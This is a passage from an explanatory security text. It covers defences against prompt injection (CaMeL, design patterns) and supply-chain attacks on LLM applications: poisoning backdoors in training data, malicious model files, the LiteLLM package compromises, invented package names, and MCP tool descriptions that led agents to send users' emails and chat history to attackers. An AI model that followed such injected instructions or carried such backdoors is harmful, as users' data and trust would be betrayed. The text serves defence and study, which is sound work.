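Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system that keeps track of this (Debenedetti et al., 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*). It extends Willison's earlier proposal, the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model has tools and another reads untrusted text.

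In CaMeL, the planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, never the tools' results. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call, in what order, and how to use the results. When a step requires interpreting a message or document, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only fill in predefined fields, such as an invoice number. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

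The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits all their sources, and only people allowed to read all of those values may read the result. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies, which people write in advance as ordinary code. If a call breaks a policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user whether to allow it.

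Suppose the user asks the email assistant to tell the supplier when its invoice will be paid. The supplier's address is in the user's address book and the payment record is in the user's private files.

| Step in the program | Carried out by | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the supplier's latest message | Mail tool | User and supplier |
| Extract the invoice number | Quarantined model | User and supplier |
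| Find the payment record | File tool | User only |
| Extract the payment date | Quarantined model | User only |
| Send the date to the supplier | Mail tool, after a policy check | The supplier is not on the list, so the interpreter asks the user |

Suppose the message contains an injected instruction to send a confidential contract. The planning model never reads the message, so the injection cannot add a step to the program that fetches or sends the contract. The quarantined model does read it and may follow the injection, but its output can only fill the invoice field. At worst, it supplies the wrong number and the user sees a date for the wrong invoice.

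Separating the models is not enough without the labels. If the user asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in the supplier's message, sending is part of the plan. An attacker who controls the message can then supply a different address. The labels show that the new recipient has no right to read the contract, so the interpreter stops the call.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and 629 test cases that add injections to such tasks. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, against 84 percent for a system with no defence. It also used nearly three times as much text on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, but this matters less here than in a test of a model trained to resist injections,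 because CaMeL's guarantees come from the structure of the program and also hold for new injections.

CaMeL loses some tasks because of its design. If the user tells the assistant to do whatever the supplier's message asks, the planning model can't write a program, because the next step depends on text withheld from it. CaMeL also has trouble when a tool returns loosely organised text and the planning model has to predict what it will contain.

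CaMeL doesn't stop false content in the answer itself. If the user asks for a summary of the supplier's message, an injection can make the quarantined model write a misleading one without any forbidden tool call. One AgentDojo attack tries to make the assistant recommend a particular hotel. Some information can also leak indirectly. If a program loads a web page once for each unread message, the page's owner can count the messages. Someone also has to write the policies. Policies that are too loose let data out, and ones that are too strict bring back the stream of approval requests that people stop reading.

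### Simpler designs, and what products have adopted

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs based on one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. CaMeL is an elaborate example of one of them. The simplest design lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions without ever seeing the results, which would suit a customer service bot that opens the right form. Another fixes the list of tool calls in advance, so an injection can't add a step. It doesn't label the data, though, so an injection can still change what an email says.

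A third design gives each document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer. The email assistant could use it to get a yes or no on whether each message is urgent. A malicious marketing email could then get a false yes, but it couldn't hide a contract deadline that appears in another message. For many narrow products, a design like this would provide most of the protection with much less effort.

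General-purpose agents are harder to protect because they have to look at a screen before they know what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a planner write out all the possible branches of a task before the agent saw any untrusted content. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this design kept at most 57 percent of leading models' performance. An attacker could still alter what appeared on the screen to push the agent down a branch that was valid but wrong.

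Willison pointed out that neither CaMeL nor the design patterns help users who combine tools from different sources themselves, since no single developer controls the whole system. Companies have borrowed parts of these designs. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes a second model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes against the user's goal. This model receives only information about the action, so text on the web page can't reach it directly. But the agent that proposes the actions still reads the page, so the check doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee.

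## Supply chain: compromised models, data, packages and tool servers

CaMeL's guarantees hold only if its interpreter and tools do what the developer thinks they do. If the developer installs them from a public package index and gets a version that steals passwords, the attack succeeds before anyone uses the application. An application's supply chain is the outside models, data, code packages and tool servers it is built on.

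### Model files that run code

Developers often download models from public hubs such as Hugging Face as files of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. For years these files were usually saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading the file can therefore run an attacker's code with the developer's access rights, which might let the attacker collect passwords or reach other machines.

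Hubs scan uploads for dangerous calls, but the scanners can miss them. In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. The malicious instructions came at the start of a file that was broken further on. The scanner could not process the broken file, but Python runs the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the error. The uploads looked more like tests of the technique than attacks on real victims.

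A newer format, safetensors, holds only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged, so loading it runs no code. Refusing every other format is an easy and effective check. Some models also come with separate program files, which the developer still has to read or refuse. A safe format also does not protect against weights that produce harmful behaviour.

### Backdoors planted in training data

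Companies train models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish pages that plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. As is normal, they trained the larger models on proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the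 trigger, then gibberish. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Poisoning 0.1 percent, a share used in earlier work, would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

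The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results are good evidence against measuring poisoning risk as a percentage of the training data, but they are far from showing that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant forward someone's files. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and one more useful to an attacker may need more poisoned examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, which is modest for a language model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training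 companies do afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Model makers can filter their training data and search the finished model for backdoors. Application developers can do little except choose the maker carefully, since ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger that activates a backdoor.

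Planting false documents in a search index is easier than putting a backdoor in a model's weights. It leaves the model unchanged and takes effect as soon as the application retrieves a planted document. For example, an attacker could add a file with false bank details for the supplier to the folders that the email assistant searches. The file needs no injected instruction, so even a model that resisted every injection might pass the details on as fact. The attack affects only applications that search that index, and the owner can stop it by deleting the file, whereas a backdoor in the weights affects every application built on the model. Restricting who can add documents and recording where each one came from both help to protect the index.

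### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets an application use models from many companies through one interface. Users and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Each install relies on PyPI's copy being the work of LiteLLM's developers, but twice in 2026 PyPI offered copies that were not.

On 24 March an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. LiteLLM's developers believe that a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner they ran on the project's code without pinning its version, had read the credentials for publishing releases. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that give access to other machines.

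One version of the malware ran during installation, before the developer had used the package. According to *LiteLLM Hack*, which FutureSearch published the day after it reported the malware, a mistake made this version start endless copies of itself, which drew attention to the attack.

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. Both work out to roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute, so the sources differ mainly on how long the files were available. PyPI runs the index and should have the more accurate figure, though LiteLLM also says about 40 minutes. Neither total measures the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

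Many of those affected may never have heard of LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it directly, and 88 percent of them would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. Anyone who freshly installed one of those packages while a malicious version was available could have received the malware.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system and began signing its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. In October an attacker got through anyway. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the steps, based on the company's own investigation:

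1. In May, a LiteLLM developer accidentally published the master key to a system that runs the company's AI agents. The company noticed and removed the key from view but forgot to cancel it.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to get into that system and found an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed the token only to propose changes, but it carried the full rights of the organisation's owner.
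3. With those rights the attacker stole tokens belonging to two engineers.
4. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at a lookalike copy of the code, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week so that it could publish more often. A researcher reported the malware within half an hour, and PyPI blocked it after about an hour and 45 minutes.

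### Package names that models invent

Coding assistants give attackers another way to distribute malware because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model for code many times, note the package names it invents, and publish malware under those names. A developer who trusts the assistant then installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 recommended packages that did not exist. According to the summary of their results in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7 percent of recommended packages were invented, under 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones.

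Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026. The models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8 percent, more than both Claude models but within the range of the commercial ones. The lowest rate was no lower than GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several companies, although the package indexes' rules block some of those names. Churilov tested models answering from memory, so an agent that looks packages up before recommending them may do much better.

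Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and Churilov found a malware record for only one of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the indexes removed it. On this evidence, a hijacked package that people already use is the more pressing danger, since the March version of LiteLLM was downloaded tens of thousands of times within an hour.

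Checking that a suggested package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. It is safer to let an assistant install only packages from an approved list, or at least to check a package's age and owner first.

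### Tool servers and add-ons

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting an application to tools that other people have written and may also run. Each tool server supplies descriptions of its tools, which the application adds to the model's context window. A malicious server can therefore put instructions to the model in these descriptions, which reach it before the application retrieves anything else.

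In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool's description on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a tool that supposedly added two numbers but whose description also contained instructions about a trusted email tool from another server. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

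A careful user might have spotted those instructions when installing the server. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, describes an attack that hid them until after installation. The malicious server offered a tool that returned a random fact, and the user approved its harmless description. When the server started for the second time, it supplied a new description, and the application did not tell the user. The new description made the agent redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history.

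The random-fact tool's description was enough to manipulate the agent, even if the agent never called the tool, so running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped. Cursor asked the user to approve the outgoing message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen chats were on the same line, too far to the right to be visible.

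Invariant Labs also tried an ordinary indirect injection, sent as a WhatsApp message. It worked too, but took more effort and obtained only the user's contacts. The company suggested that models may give more authority to tool descriptions than to tool results, which would make a malicious server more dangerous than a malicious message. The company sells protection for agents and reported demonstrations rather than success rates, so it is unclear how often the attack would work on today's models.

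Applications can detect such a change by storing a hash of each approved description. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. If the current description's hash doesn't match the stored one, the application can block the tool and show the user the new description. Invariant Labs recommended this check, along with showing users the whole description from the start.

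Agents also accept add-ons called skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes programs. A malicious skill could mislead the model through its text or attack the computer through its code. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a related case, in which an instruction file in a Downloads folder was written to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install a malicious package.

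In a more conventional attack, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. The copies on Anthropic's official channels were clean. The tampered copy gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it, according to Arghire (2026) in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*.

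### Checks on where components come from

The two LiteLLM attacks make a useful test of the standard defences, because they hit the same package seven months apart by different routes.

| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes, made before the attack | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
| Three-day wait before installing new releases | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
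| Accepting only releases from the project's own build system | Blocks the malware, which the attacker uploaded directly | Fails, because that system built the malware |
| Inventory of components | Shows who needs to change their passwords | Shows who needs to change their passwords |

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package an application uses. The hash matters because a version number alone does not guarantee the contents. Until July 2026, PyPI allowed new files to be added to old releases. It now rejects files added more than 14 days after a release, as Willison noted on his blog. A lock file protects only the application that uses it. People who install a published library get whatever dependency versions the library's requirements allow, even if its developer uses a lock file.

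PyPI also recommends waiting before installing a new release, and gives three days as an example. That would have been more than enough in both cases, but it delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. It also depends on someone else finding the malware in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports from users in March, and if everyone waited, automated scanners and researchers would have to find the malware instead.

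Trusted Publishing, as PyPI calls it, restricts releases to the project's own build system and replaces long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived credentials. Users can also check a signed record of how the release was made. FutureSearch wrote after the March attack that this "would have prevented" it, which is probably right. But attackers may then target the build system, as they did in October. Trusted Publishing itself can also have flaws. Adebayo (2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that a flaw in the version used by npm, the main index for JavaScript, exposed more than 1,500 packages.

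An inventory doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but a company that doesn't know it uses LiteLLM won't know to replace its stolen passwords. The inventory should cover models, datasets and tool servers as well as code. Using fewer components is also safer. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python package for Mistral's models, and LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that package.

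A signature shows where a component came from, but not how it behaves. The owner of a malicious tool server can sign each new description, and a model maker can sign weights without knowing they contain a backdoor. Testing helps, but it can miss a backdoor with a secret trigger or a server that changes on its second start. Developers therefore also need to limit what even trusted components can access. Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code but not its publishing credentials. If Trivy had not had access to those credentials, the March attacker would have had to find another way to compromise LiteLLM.
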